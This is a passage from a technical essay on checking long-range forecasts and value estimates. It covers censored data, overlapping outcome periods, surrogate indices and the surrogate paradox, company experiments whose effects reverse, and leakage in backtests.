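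The assumption is harder to defend for forecasting questions than for wells. Lehmann points out that these questions can concern unrelated events that don't come from a common population. For example, the outcome of a 2016 question about a treaty is little help in predicting the outcome of a 2022 question about AI.

The weights also cannot extend the tested horizon. If no well is more than ten years old, G is zero at twenty years and the weight would be one divided by zero. Problems start at shorter horizons, where a handful of old cases stand in for hundreds of newer ones. *Calibrated Transfer Learning for Survival Prediction and Treatment Inference* (2026) therefore reports no score at horizons where G is below 0.05, because one case would count as more than twenty.

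More detailed weights can make the estimate worse. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, examined what happens when G is calculated using information that reveals when each case's observation will end, such as the drilling date in the example. The probability of being observed for ten years is then zero for a newer well and one for an older well. All the weights become 1 or 0, and the failure rate returns to 52%.

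Kvamme and Borgan met a version of this problem in music-streaming records used to predict when customers would cancel. One model ignored customers once their follow-up ended, which made cancellations look too common. At the longest horizons, it scored better than a model that handled those customers properly, even after Kvamme and Borgan replaced the usual weights with more flexible ones.

Their alternative applies when the tester knows the end date of every case. At each horizon, it scores only the cases that started at least that long ago, including those that resolved early. All 200 wells count at five years, with a failure rate of 24%, but only the older 100 count at ten years, with a failure rate of 40%. The method needs no weights, but anyone who applies the ten-year rate to the newer wells still assumes that they resemble the older ones.

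### Counting independent outcomes

Thirty years of data contain 21 ten-year periods if a new one starts every year, but only three that don't overlap. Neighbouring periods share nine of their ten years. If the yearly values are independent, averaging all 21 periods gives about as much precision as averaging 2.5 non-overlapping ones. This is slightly worse than using three separate decades, because the years near either end of the data appear in fewer periods and get less weight.

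Treating the 21 periods as independent makes an estimator look far better tested than it is. Suppose an estimator assigned a 90% probability each time to average growth exceeding 1% over the next ten years, and growth did so every time. With three independent outcomes, the 95% confidence interval for the estimator's true success rate runs from 29% to 100%, whereas with 21 it would run from 84% to 100%.

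Even very long records contain few long periods that don't overlap. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) used about 150 years of data per country, with the first 48 years set aside to fit the first forecast. The remaining years contained 93 ten-year periods over which to measure each country's economic growth, but at most ten of these didn't overlap. For 25-year periods the numbers were 78 and four, and for 50-year periods they were 53 and two.

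Adding more questions or countries helps less than expected because a single event can affect many outcomes at once. Charles Dillon notes in an analysis for Rethink Priorities that someone could make hundreds of ten-year forecasts today and still get few independent tests. For instance, the pandemic probably affected many forecasts made in 2015 on different topics.

If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, n outcomes give about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The table shows how this affects the 95% interval when 30% of the events forecast at 30% have happened.

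| Forecasts | Correlation | Effective number | Approximate interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 21–39% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 17 | 8–52% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9 | 0–60% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 1–59% |

If the correlation between outcomes is 0.1, the effective number of independent forecasts is at most ten, however many are made. Even if the observed rate across a thousand forecasts about the same decade exactly matched the forecast rate, the data would still be compatible with a true rate of half or nearly double the forecast. Forecasts from different decades would help much more, but collecting them takes decades.

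### Long-range forecasts that have come due

Few people have recorded long-range forecasts in a form that can be scored. Luke Muehlhauser, who searched for such forecasts for Open Philanthropy, concluded that it is hard to learn much from past forecasting exercises. Some forecasts were too vague to score, such as one from 1964 of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, since a chess program might or might not count. Others were precise but came without probabilities, which are needed to measure calibration. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% confident in each one, but badly overconfident if they were 90% confident.

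Most exercises also lacked a simple baseline, so a good record might only mean that the questions were easy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known studies went back to check the results, which suggests that the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. A study that doesn't randomly assign forecasters to methods also cannot easily show which method improved accuracy.

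The forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored avoid many of these problems. In 1988, 13 people estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list of 21 and also answered 40 questions about changes to borders, including secessions. The first group included four specialists in nuclear proliferation, and the second included 11, as well as nine specialists in borders. The rest were generalists, well-educated professionals from other fields.

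The table gives the average Brier scores. The baseline predicts the rate at which events actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Proliferation: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Proliferation: baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
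| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

On proliferation, almost all of the specialists' advantage came from refinement, where they averaged 0.032 against the generalists' 0.054. Their calibration terms were nearly the same, at 0.002 and 0.003, so measuring calibration alone would hardly have shown that the specialists knew more. At 25 years, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists.

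*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, also reports the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the AUC on proliferation fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for specialists and from 0.93 to 0.89 for generalists. On borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75 for both groups.

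These figures are impressive for forecasts that took about a minute per country. But the researchers deliberately chose outcomes that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and some of the questions were easy. For example, it was easy in 1997 to give Sweden a lower probability than Pakistan. The scale also allowed only multiples of 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero, so we cannot tell from the data whether people can distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% risk.

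The evidence on proliferation also rests on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan and North Korea appear in both the 1988 and the 1997 forecasts, so the 42 questions include five events. The statistical tests compare the groups on 126 combinations of question and horizon as though these were independent, which makes the specialists' advantage look more certain than it is.

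Specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years. Because history could have gone differently, Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if Iran had become one, and the specialists' advantage grew slightly. When they assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had acquired nuclear weapons as well, the difference in Brier scores shrank from 0.03 to 0.02.

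Economic data provide many more outcomes, although the forecasts come from models that researchers ran on past data, not from predictions published at the time. Lunsford and West tested six simple models on 136 series covering ten variables, such as economic growth, inflation and interest rates. Each model gave a range that should contain the series' average over the coming period 68% of the time. They chose 68% because their data had too few separate periods to test a 95% range.

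For variables that tend to return to a typical level, such as growth and inflation, a model that predicts this return did well. For variables that tend to stay where they are, such as interest rates, a *random walk*, which predicts no change but allows for growing uncertainty, did better. The table shows how often the ranges contained the outcome in the median series, with the range for the middle half of the series in brackets.

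| Horizon | Growth, inflation and similar | Interest rates and similar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 70% (61–80%) | 70% (58–77%) |
| 25 years | 66% (53–78%) | 72% (39–84%) |
| 50 years | 54% (28–80%) | 78% (44–89%) |

Lunsford and West judge these models reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but none well calibrated at 50. The 50-year conclusion is less certain because each series contains only two separate 50-year periods, so even a perfect model would produce widely scattered results. The countries also went through many of the same wars and depressions, so their results are not independent.

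Models that did well on one kind of variable did not do well on the other. At a ten-year horizon, the random walk's ranges contained the outcome 95% of the time for growth and similar variables, because they were far too wide. For interest rates and similar variables, the ranges from the simplest model, which treats every year as an independent draw, contained the outcome only 13% of the time.

### Whether short-range skill predicts long-range skill

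If people who forecast well over one year also forecast well over twenty, testers could choose long-range forecasters by their short-range records. Tetlock and colleagues see some support for this, since accuracy declined more slowly on nuclear proliferation, where specialists had an early lead, than on borders, where they had none. But this compares only two topics, and the horizons overlap. Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests counted as a success for the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts from 1997, so accuracy on the 5-year forecasts partly determined accuracy on the longer ones. A cleaner test would compare accuracy over the first five years with accuracy on events that happened only after them.

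Accuracy is also hard to compare across horizons because the questions differ. Dillon analysed 47,548 forecasts from the hobbyist site PredictionBook and found better Brier scores at longer horizons (0.140 for forecasts that took more than five years to resolve, compared with 0.162 for those that resolved within a year). This is probably because the long-range questions were easier. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav compared forecasts on the same question and found that those made closer to resolution were more accurate on both PredictionBook and Metaculus.

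Dillon also found that events happened less often than forecasters had predicted, especially at long horizons, and suggests that people find it hard to give low probabilities to plausible-sounding events. Part of this pattern could come from measuring the horizon by how long a question took to resolve. If a perfect forecaster gives 50% to each of many five-year questions, about half of the events will happen at various times during the five years, and the rest will resolve as "no" at the deadline. Sorting these questions by time to resolution puts the events that happened in the short group and those that didn't in the long group. Grouping forecasts by scheduled deadline avoids this problem.

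Strong forecasters seem to lose little accuracy at horizons of up to about a year. Muehlhauser cites unpublished results from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. Its best participants, the superforecasters, were on the right side of 50% about as often 375 days before a question closed as 125 days before. Ordinary participants did no better than chance at 375 days. Muehlhauser thinks the results are compatible with accuracy declining slowly at longer horizons, but the tournament had no ten-year questions that could confirm this.

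In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,120 questions about news events, rewarding it according to the probability it had given to what happened. On 293 Metaculus questions, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and the average gap between its probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from 22 to 10 percentage points. The training questions resolved within days or weeks, so the improvement is weak evidence about the model's forecasts for 2040.

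A tournament that began in 2022 asked the same 169 superforecasters and subject experts about both the near and the distant future. Some of its 172 questions were about the risk of human extinction by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 have resolved. On those, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals failed to beat simple rules such as extending the current trend.

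Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks, so giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters would barely change the overall estimate. This result does not show that short-range skill is useless for judging those risks, since nobody yet knows which estimates are right.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. They gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Forecasters had been asked for the year this would first happen, so the question could resolve only by the event happening, and early-resolution bias may exaggerate how wrong they were. The next set of questions comes due in 2030, when the Institute will be able to compare the same people's accuracy at short horizons and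 at five to eight years.

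## Testing an estimate against short-term proxies

Early measurements provide a check on a long-term estimate before its outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a cash grant to poor families will raise their children's graduation rate by 20 percentage points in ten years. After two years, a tester can measure school enrolment and reading, and look up what graduation rates have followed such results in the past. If the rise expected from those records is 8 or 9 points, either the forecast is too high or the grant works in some way that the early measurements miss. The standard tool for this comparison is the surrogate index, which is itself a value estimate and so needs testing too.

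### Building the index

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) illustrates the method with a grant of this kind, paid when the children are eight. The figures below are invented.

The researcher uses old records of children who have already turned 18 to work out how graduation depended on their situation at age 10. She then measures the same things at age 10 for the children in the experiment.

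| Situation at age 10 | Later graduated (old records) | Share of grant group | Share of control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| In school, reads well | 80% | 60% | 45% |
| In school, reads poorly | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| Not in school | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Each child in the experiment gets the graduation rate that matches their situation. The average is 64% in the grant group and 55.5% in the control group, so the estimated effect is 8.5 percentage points.

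In symbols, S stands for the proxies, X for background characteristics recorded before the treatment, and Y for the long-term outcome:

μ(s, x) = average Y among people in the old records with S = s and X = x

estimated effect = average μ(S, X) among the treated − average μ(S, X) among the untreated

The function μ is the surrogate index. The simple difference in the last line is enough when treatment is assigned by lottery. If some kinds of people are more likely to get the treatment than others, the averages must be weighted to make the two groups comparable.

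### What has to be true

One of the method's three assumptions is *unconfounded treatment*, which means that, among people with the same recorded background, those who got the treatment would have done no better or worse without it than those who didn't get it. Random assignment satisfies this assumption.

*Surrogacy* means that among people with the same proxies and background, knowing who was treated would not help to predict the outcome. This fails if the treatment has an effect that bypasses the proxies, as in the earlier example of smaller classes that build character. It also fails if something unrecorded affects both the proxies and the outcome. Ambitious parents may raise both a child's reading at 10 and the chance of graduating at 18, in which case the link between reading and graduation in the old records is stronger than the effect of reading itself. A grant that improves reading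 without changing parents' ambition will then raise graduation by less than the index predicts.

*Comparability* means that the link between proxies and outcome is the same in the old records as in the experiment. The link may differ between countries. The World Bank blog Development Impact gives the example of measuring how job training affects early employment in Guatemala, then using Mexican records to predict later employment. The link can also change within one country. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) notes that early success often attracts further investment. If good readers in the old records went on to win scholarships, the index includes the benefit of the scholarships in the benefit of reading, so its predictions will be too high for children who won't be offered scholarships.

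Athey and colleagues prove that the data used to build the index cannot test these assumptions together, because nobody in those data has both a known treatment and a known long-term outcome. The evidence has to come from other data, usually an experiment old enough to have long-term results.

### When the proxy improves and the outcome gets worse

An index that is somewhat too high or too low may still be useful. The *surrogate paradox* is a more serious failure, in which a treatment improves the proxy and better proxy values are associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

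Imagine a drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats:

| | Few irregular beats | Many irregular beats | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated: share of patients | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Untreated: death rate | 5% | 15% | 11% |
| Treated: share of patients | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Treated: death rate | 11% | 21% | 13% |

The drug doubles the share of patients with few irregular beats, and such patients die less often whether or not they take it. An index learned from untreated patients predicts that the death rate will fall from 11% to 7%. It actually rises to 13%, because the drug's toxicity adds 6 percentage points at either level of the proxy.

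Something similar happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Its designers hoped that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths. They chose patients whose extra beats could be suppressed with drugs, so the treatment had succeeded on the proxy before the trial began. They then randomly gave each patient either the drug or a placebo. According to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), after an average of ten months 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The risk of death from an irregular heartbeat, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, was 3.6 times as high on the drugs as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9).

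These figures come from one particular kind of patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the result to other heart conditions without direct evidence. The comparability assumption therefore matters for evidence against a proxy as well as evidence for it.

Regulators have to rely on proxies when outcomes are slow to appear. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which won accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaque in the brain, although its two large trials gave conflicting results on whether it helped patients.

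*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) shows that the paradox can occur without a toxic side effect, even when raising the proxy improves the outcome on average. Suppose a school reform raises the test scores of 80 strong pupils by 10 points each and lowers those of 20 weak pupils by 20 points each, so the average score rises by 4 points. An extra point raises a strong pupil's chance of graduating by 0.1 percentage points and a weak pupil's by 1 percentage point. A higher score helps every pupil, yet the graduation rate falls by 3.2 percentage points because the weak pupils, whose chances depend most on their scores, lost points. Recording which pupils were weak before the reform would keep the index from predicting a rise in graduations.

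*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a set of conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- Higher proxy values go with better outcomes, among both treated and untreated people.
- Whatever cut-off one picks, at least as large a share of treated as of untreated people score above it.
- Among people with the same proxy value, the treated do better than the untreated.

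The school reform violates the condition about cut-offs, and a tester could discover this from test scores alone by noticing more very low scores after the reform. The heart drug violates the condition about people with the same proxy value, but a tester can discover this only by waiting and counting deaths.

### Job training with nine years of results

Athey and colleagues tested the index on the Riverside experiment from GAIN, the Californian job-training programme, which had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group. They hid Riverside's long-term results and estimated the index from 13,725 people in three other places, ignoring who had been treated there. The outcome was the average employment rate over 36 quarters, which the programme actually raised by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

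| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index | Standard error of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 0.9 |

Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, which had a large early effect that faded. Anyone who expected the effect of the first six quarters to last would have overestimated the nine-year average by more than 80%. The index came within 0.3 points of that average because the old records reflected how early employment tends to fade.

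This is a good result, but it was easier to achieve than it looks. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which contribute about 2 of the 6.4 points, so the index only had to predict the remaining 4.4. Also, a researcher without the nine-year results would not have known to stop at six quarters, and at four the index was still well short. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that researchers don't have to guess which proxies to use for the next programme.

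Because they had the long-term results, the researchers could also test the assumptions. They tested surrogacy by checking whether treatment still predicted employment once the proxies were known. With one quarter of data, it did so by 5.2 points. With six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. They tested comparability by comparing people in Riverside with people elsewhere who had the same proxies. At six quarters, their outcomes differed by 1.1 points, which is too much to attribute to chance.

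The index probably stayed accurate despite this because a uniform difference between places cancels out when we subtract the untreated group's result from the treated group's. The estimate goes wrong if an extra quarter of early work is worth more in one place than in the other, and the comparability test does not distinguish the two cases. That error grows when the treatment moves the proxies a lot, as it did here.

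Without the surrogacy and comparability assumptions, the early data barely constrain the estimate of the nine-year effect. If surrogacy might fail to any degree, six quarters of data are compatible with an effect anywhere between −18.6 and +12.4 points. If comparability might fail instead, the range is −7.6 to +19.4 points.

A test on one programme cannot show how often the method works. Bernard and colleagues repeated the exercise on nine randomised trials in developing countries, including trials of cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, with outcomes measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. The index underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever statistical method they used to build it. They attribute this partly to missing proxies. The evidence was inconclusive on whether longer gaps before the long-term outcome made the bias worse, which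 is the most important question for anyone estimating value at a distant horizon.

How well the index predicted outcomes in the old records did not indicate how biased it would be. An index can predict who will do well without capturing what a treatment changes, so a tester can't use a good fit as evidence that the index is safe.

The index was also more precise than the trials' own long-term results, with standard errors about half as large (52%). If the bias were 0.05 standard deviations every time, the index would typically be closer to the truth than a trial with a standard error above about 0.06. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the effect. This seems risky for any single programme, because an index that underestimates on average across nine trials could still overestimate the effect in a tenth, and later investments of the kind described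 above push it towards overestimating.

A biased index may still lead to good decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used early data to decide which customers to target and compared the results with revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from the actual effect. Choosing customers by their revenue in the first one to six months, without converting it into a long-term prediction, was not detectably better than existing practice.

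### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Netflix tests changes to its recommendation algorithms by giving each version, or *arm*, to a random group of members. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 such tests with 1,098 arms to check whether 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions as 63 days. They used an *autosurrogate*, which predicts a measure's long-term value from early readings of the same measure, in this case its 63-day average from its first 14 daily values. An arm qualified for launch if its effect was positive and statistically significant.

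The two methods agreed about 95% of the time. The abstract also reports "79% and 65% recall", which sounds like two versions of the same statistic, but the body of the paper makes clear that the 79% is precision:

- Of the arms that the 14-day index would have launched, 79% also qualified at 63 days (*precision*).
- Of the arms that qualified at 63 days, the 14-day index would have launched 65% (*recall*).

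If the 95% refers to the decision whether to launch, these percentages imply roughly the following counts:

| | Qualified at 63 days | Did not qualify at 63 days |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at 14 days | 68 | 18 |
| No launch at 14 days | 37 | 975 |

Only about one arm in ten qualified at 63 days, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the 63-day decisions about 90% of the time. This makes the 95% agreement much less impressive, and precision and recall are more informative. The index made mistakes, but it never recommended launching an arm that turned out to be significantly harmful at 63 days.

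Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the successes is acceptable because Netflix could run more tests. It would need about 53% more to find as many good changes as before, and shortening the tests from two months to two weeks could make room for up to 300% more. This argument is reasonable for a company that makes hundreds of small decisions a year, but it does not apply to a government that will reform its pension system once.

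The comparison is also an imperfect test of how well early results predict later ones. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, and if an arm happened to get unusually active members, its 14-day and 63-day readings are both too high. On the other hand, some arms qualified at 63 days only by luck, so failing to launch them was not a mistake. The comparison also stops at 63 days, and Netflix presumably cares about its members for longer than that.

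### Effects that reverse after months or years

Companies sometimes run longer experiments but publish few of them. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a day-long workshop.

Most participants thought effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. Microsoft had reported that it could not find any experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other. But the size of an effect often changes. A badge that Pinterest added to bring users back raised daily activity by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. When the music service Pandora changed how many adverts it played, the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

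Most of the reversals that participants did know of involved changes to content quality or pricing, or aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games. In the clearest case, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer *quality terms*, the parts of the ranking formula that push down low-quality posts. Removing the terms against clickbait and against pages that exist mainly to show adverts had the largest effect. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than users with the normal feed.

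An autosurrogate based on the first month would have favored removing the quality terms, and data from more users would only have made that wrong answer look more certain. A change can also lower engagement at first and raise it later. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of the comparison group after three months. Facebook found that sending only relevant notifications reduced the time people spent on the site at first and increased it after a year.

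The experts' view that such cases are rare is only partly reassuring. They have seen far more experiments than the public has, and they suspect that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals are interesting. But the experiments that run for a long time are a selected sample. Teams usually stop an ordinary experiment early if its effect is very large in either direction, and companies mostly reserve planned long-term experiments for their most important changes. Treatments that look bad in the first week hardly ever run long enough for anyone to learn whether they would have recovered. Sigerson and colleagues themselves say that systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce.

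Participants also agreed that a simple autosurrogate is hard to beat. They mostly meant that it leads to the same decisions as the long-term result, which is easier than estimating the size of the effect correctly. Autosurrogates do worse when the outcome is a rare event such as booking a holiday, when a product is new, or when earning more now drives users away later. Even in these cases, many participants distrusted complicated indices, because managers lose faith in a number if nobody can explain why it moved.

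Confidence intervals around a surrogate index are often too narrow because they allow for chance in the sample but not for the possibility that the assumptions are false. The index also leaves out variation in the outcome that the proxies don't predict, so weak proxies can produce a very stable estimate. In the GAIN results, the index had its smallest standard error with one quarter of data, which was also when it was furthest from the real effect. Its 95% interval ran from about 0.5 to 1.7 points, but the real effect was 6.4.

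### Learning the link from past experiments

People who are most active on a website this week will probably be the most active next year too, partly because they have more free time. Early and late activity are therefore strongly correlated in records of ordinary users, even if a change that raises activity this week has no effect on activity next year. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, several methods that rely on such records gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. The workshop participants preferred to estimate the relationship between the proxy and the long-term outcome from past experiments, by checking whether treatments that raised one also raised the other.

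The obvious way to test a proxy, regressing estimated long-term effects on estimated short-term effects across many experiments, is biased because each experiment estimates both effects from the same people. If chance puts more enthusiastic users in the treatment group, both effects will look too high. The regression still finds a strong relationship even after randomly reshuffling who counts as treated, which removes any real effects.

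Suppose a website tests various headlines. Those that attract more clicks tend to put people off in the long run, so across experiments the true effects on clicks and on retention have a covariance of −0.3. The true effects on clicks have a variance of 1, which makes the true slope −0.3. Sampling error adds another 1 to the variance of the click effects. Since users who click more also tend to stay longer, the errors in the two estimates have a covariance of +0.8. The regression then gives

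(−0.3 + 0.8) / (1 + 1) = +0.25

and the website concludes that clickbait is good for retention.

Larger experiments reduce the problem because they reduce the sampling error. Splitting the users of each experiment randomly into two halves and estimating both effects in each half also helps. Because errors in one half are unrelated to errors in the other, the covariance between click effects in one half and retention effects in the other is the true value, −0.3, and the covariance between click effects in the two halves is 1. Dividing the first covariance by the second gives the correct slope, −0.3.

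However, removing the shared error does not always help in *choosing* a proxy. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) illustrates this with two candidates whose true covariances with the long-term outcome are 1.0 and 0.8. Shared error adds 1.0 to the better candidate and 0.4 to the other, so the observed values are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the error recovers the true values but shrinks the gap between the candidates from 0.8 to 0.2. The uncertainty from having a limited number of experiments stays the same, so ranking the candidates as reliably as before takes sixteen times as many experiments.

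Provenzano found this pattern in an archive of 262 experiments with 69 candidate proxies. In a simulation built to resemble the archive, uncorrected estimates ordered 82% of pairs of candidates correctly, compared with 73% and 64% for two methods that removed all of the shared error. The advantage of uncorrected estimates depends on the better proxies also having more shared error, which was roughly true in the archive but would be false for the website with the clickbait headlines. A company can check whether this holds for its own proxies by ranking them on split halves and comparing the result with their ranking by shared error.

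*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) avoids the surrogacy assumption by predicting the long-term effect directly. Using 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, the method finds past experiments whose effects followed a similar path over the first 20 days and uses them to predict the new experiment's effect on day 55. This allows a treatment to keep affecting people in ways the proxies miss, as long as the treatments in the matched experiments did the same. The method still has trouble with a treatment unlike any the company has tried before.

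When the real outcome can be measured but is too noisy to base a decision on, it can be combined with a proxy. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) derives how much weight to give each. The proxy's weight should fall as the experiment grows, because more users make the direct measurement more precise but do not make the proxy match the outcome any better.

### How to validate a proxy

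Even one long experiment can expose a bad proxy, but to learn an index from experiments alone, Sigerson and colleagues say that a company needs at least as many as the index has components, and usually many more for a precise answer. The number of experiments can also overstate how much information they provide. For a typical proxy, Provenzano's 262 experiments carried about as much information as ten equally informative ones, because a few with unusually large effects dominated the results.

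Ruling out reversals takes more experiments than most organisations have. If ten long experiments show no change of sign, the true rate of reversals could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to below 5% takes 59 experiments with no reversals, and this assumes the experiments are independent, representative and large enough for their signs to be clear.

With that in mind, a validation could go as follows:

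1. Write down the decision, the target horizon and the kind of treatment before looking at any long-term results. A proxy that works for changes to notifications may fail for changes to ranking.
2. List the ways in which the treatment could affect the outcome without moving the proxy, and add a measurement for each where possible. For a change to a news feed, this might include how often people hide posts or say that they regret the time they spent.
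3. Check the early data for groups whose proxy got worse, even if the average improved.
4. Choose some ordinary and some unpromising treatments at random and keep them running to the longest horizon that is affordable and safe. Otherwise the sample will contain mostly treatments that somebody already believed in.
5. Learn the index from some of the experiments and score it on others. Within each scoring experiment, use different people to make the decision and to measure its result. When Provenzano used the same people for both, the apparent benefit of choosing by an uncorrected proxy more than doubled.
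6. Compare the index with an autosurrogate and with a rule of never acting. Report wrong signs, regret and errors in size separately, along with how often the 95% intervals contain the long-term result.
7. Keep running occasional long experiments once people rely on the proxy, because they will start to look for treatments that raise it (the section on optimisation pressure covers what happens then).

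## Running today's estimator on past episodes

Proxies help check new actions whose outcomes are still years away. For past actions, the outcomes are already known, so a tester can compare them with what today's estimator would have predicted at the time. Such a backtest can check a twenty-year prediction in an afternoon. But the estimator, the data and the tester all come from after the events, so any of them can leak knowledge of the outcome into the test.

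### The protocol

Suppose a transport ministry has an estimator that predicts how traffic on a new road will grow over ten years.

1. **Choose the episodes** by a rule written down before anyone looks at results. "Every road approved between 1975 and 2010" works. "Well-known road projects" does not, because projects often become well known for how they turned out.
2. **Set an as-of date** for each episode, such as the day the ministry approved the road.
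3. **Freeze the information.** The estimator gets only what existed on that date, in the version that existed then. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998–2001. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so an estimator working "as of 2000" would get numbers that nobody had in 2000.
4. **Record the estimate** and the version of the estimator before opening the outcomes.
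5. **Score it at several horizons**, for example 1, 5, 10 and 20 years, and report the number of episodes at each.
6. **Hold out whole eras and whole kinds of episode** when training the estimator.

The as-of date also limits the training data. In 2000, nobody knew the ten-year result of any road opened after 1990, so an estimator tested as of 2000 cannot learn from those results.

### Why random splits flatter an estimator

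Many testers set aside a random fifth of their records and train on the rest. Suppose the ministry has 300 roads, 100 opened in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000. Over the ten years after opening, traffic grew by an average of 20% on the 1980 roads, 60% on the 1990 roads and 10% on the 2000 roads, mostly because of fuel prices and the economy. Within each group, roads typically differ from the average by 5 percentage points. A crude estimator uses only a road's opening year and predicts the average growth of the training roads from that year. If there are none, it predicts the average of the other years.

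| Roads tested | Prediction | Actual average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of all roads | 20%, 60% or 10%, by year | the same | 5 points |
| All roads from 1980 | 35% | 20% | 15 points |
| All roads from 1990 | 15% | 60% | 45 points |
| All roads from 2000 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

The random split makes the estimator look excellent, but the estimator has only learned what happened in each decade. A road that opens next year belongs to a new group, so the larger errors are the relevant ones. Only the last test also predicts later roads from earlier ones. Long outcome periods that start in neighbouring years overlap, so the tester should drop training episodes whose outcome period runs into the test era.

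Other data can reveal the opening year even if it is deleted, so deleting it would not solve the problem. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), researchers gave the language model gpt-6-luna undated economic data and headlines from 147 different months, and it named the exact month 81% of the time. They found no sign in further tests that the study's forecasts used this knowledge, but a tester has to check for this each time.

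In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) split their data more carefully. They trained a forecasting model on news up to April 2025, tested it on questions from May to August 2025 drawn from different news outlets, and did not look at the test results until the end.

### Questions that give away their answers

Suppose a time traveller from 2035 asks you whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that the answer must be yes, because the traveller couldn't yet know that it was no. A backtest run in 2025 would have the same flaw, called *logical leakage*, if it included a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have resolved as "no" by 2025.

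The answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be inferred this way. The cause is the early-resolution bias described in the section on calibration, except that here the forecaster can exploit it. The remedy is again to keep only questions whose deadline has passed.

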